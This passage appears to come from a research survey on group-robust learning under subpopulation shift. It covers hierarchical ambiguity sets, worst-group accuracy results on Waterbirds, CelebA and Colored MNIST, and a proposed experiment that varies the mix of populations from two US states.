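Subpopulation shift assumes that nothing changes within each group. To test what happens when this is false, Jo and colleagues altered only the rarest group in each benchmark. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in the training data but all wore them in the test data. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test. For Colored MNIST, they rotated the rarest group's test images by 90 degrees.

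Their *hierarchical ambiguity set* allows two kinds of change. The mixing vector can be anywhere in the simplex, as in Group DRO, and each group's distribution can also move within a ball:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{k}\beta_kQ_k:\ \beta\in\Delta,\quad W_\infty(Q_k,P_k)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_k}}\Big\}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples in group $k$, so small groups get larger balls. In Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Examples can move only to positions with the same label, which makes the surrogate a valid upper bound, unlike the surrogate for mixtures of conditionals.

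| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Original: Group DRO | Original: hierarchical set | Changed group: Group DRO | Changed group: hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

When the groups stay the same, the extra robustness adds about one point at most. When they change, it adds between 2 and 12. The glasses cost Group DRO almost 30 points, so a method can be fully protected against new proportions and still fail on a small change within one group. (Waterbirds seems easier after the change because the original labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, the original scores are 94.1% and 95.1%.)

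Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, criticise this approach for using a single gradient step to search for the worst features and for requiring a grid search to choose the radii. Kim and colleagues' method does both. Shen and colleagues instead learn the radii from validation data during training, and replace the search with an exact formula when there are two labels and the final layer is linear. In that case, the worst move of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the log-odds of the correct label by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the coefficient vector. The same idea would work for Kim and colleagues' soft labels. Because the loss is convex in the log-odds, we would only have to check the largest possible increase and decrease in the log-odds.

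### A direct test of changed proportions

To test whether mixtures of conditionals protect against changed proportions, we could vary the proportions and measure accuracy at each value. This requires real populations that differ in how labels depend on inputs. The four groups of Waterbirds are unsuitable as sources because each has only one class. Each group's conditional distribution therefore gives its class a probability of one, and a mixture with constant weights gives every image the same probability of showing a waterbird.

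Hospitals or regions are more suitable. The later study of TabPFN by Kim and colleagues includes income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, and scores every combination of label and attribute instead of one group. But it transfers between whole states. A direct test could mix two of them:

1. From each state, set aside some people as unlabelled target inputs and others as labelled test cases.
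2. Build eleven targets in which the share $\lambda$ of people from Michigan rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the rest from Arizona.
3. Train each method on the labelled source data and the unlabelled inputs of one target at a time, with settings chosen in advance or from source data alone.
4. Plot accuracy and cross-entropy loss on the test cases against $\lambda$.

In medicine, such changes happen outside experiments. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered and notes that the proportions of these groups may change as clinical practice changes.

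A classifier trained once, by ERM, Group DRO or balancing, gives a straight line in a plot of error against $\lambda$, because its error is $\lambda$ times its error in one state plus $1-\lambda$ times its error in the other. A method that uses target inputs trains a new classifier for each $\lambda$, so its curve can bend. If the method protects against changed proportions, its error at the worst $\lambda$ should be lower than that of ERM, and the plot would also show how much higher its error is than ERM's at the original mix.

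To identify the cause of any benefit, we would run the method with all four combinations of zero or positive $\varepsilon_1$ and uniform or worst-case weights. If uniform weights did as well as worst-case weights at every $\lambda$, the gain would come from averaging the models or moving the features. We could also pool the labelled data, with 90% from one state, and compare random subsamples with deliberately varied ones, as suggested earlier. From the sampling arithmetic, we would expect only the varied subsamples to help much at the far end of the plot.

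Finally, we would repeat the test after selecting people so that both states have similar inputs. The constant-weight model is then nearly correct, and the worst-case guarantee should hold, apart from estimation error. Without this selection, the correct weights vary from person to person, and Group DRO or DORM may do better.
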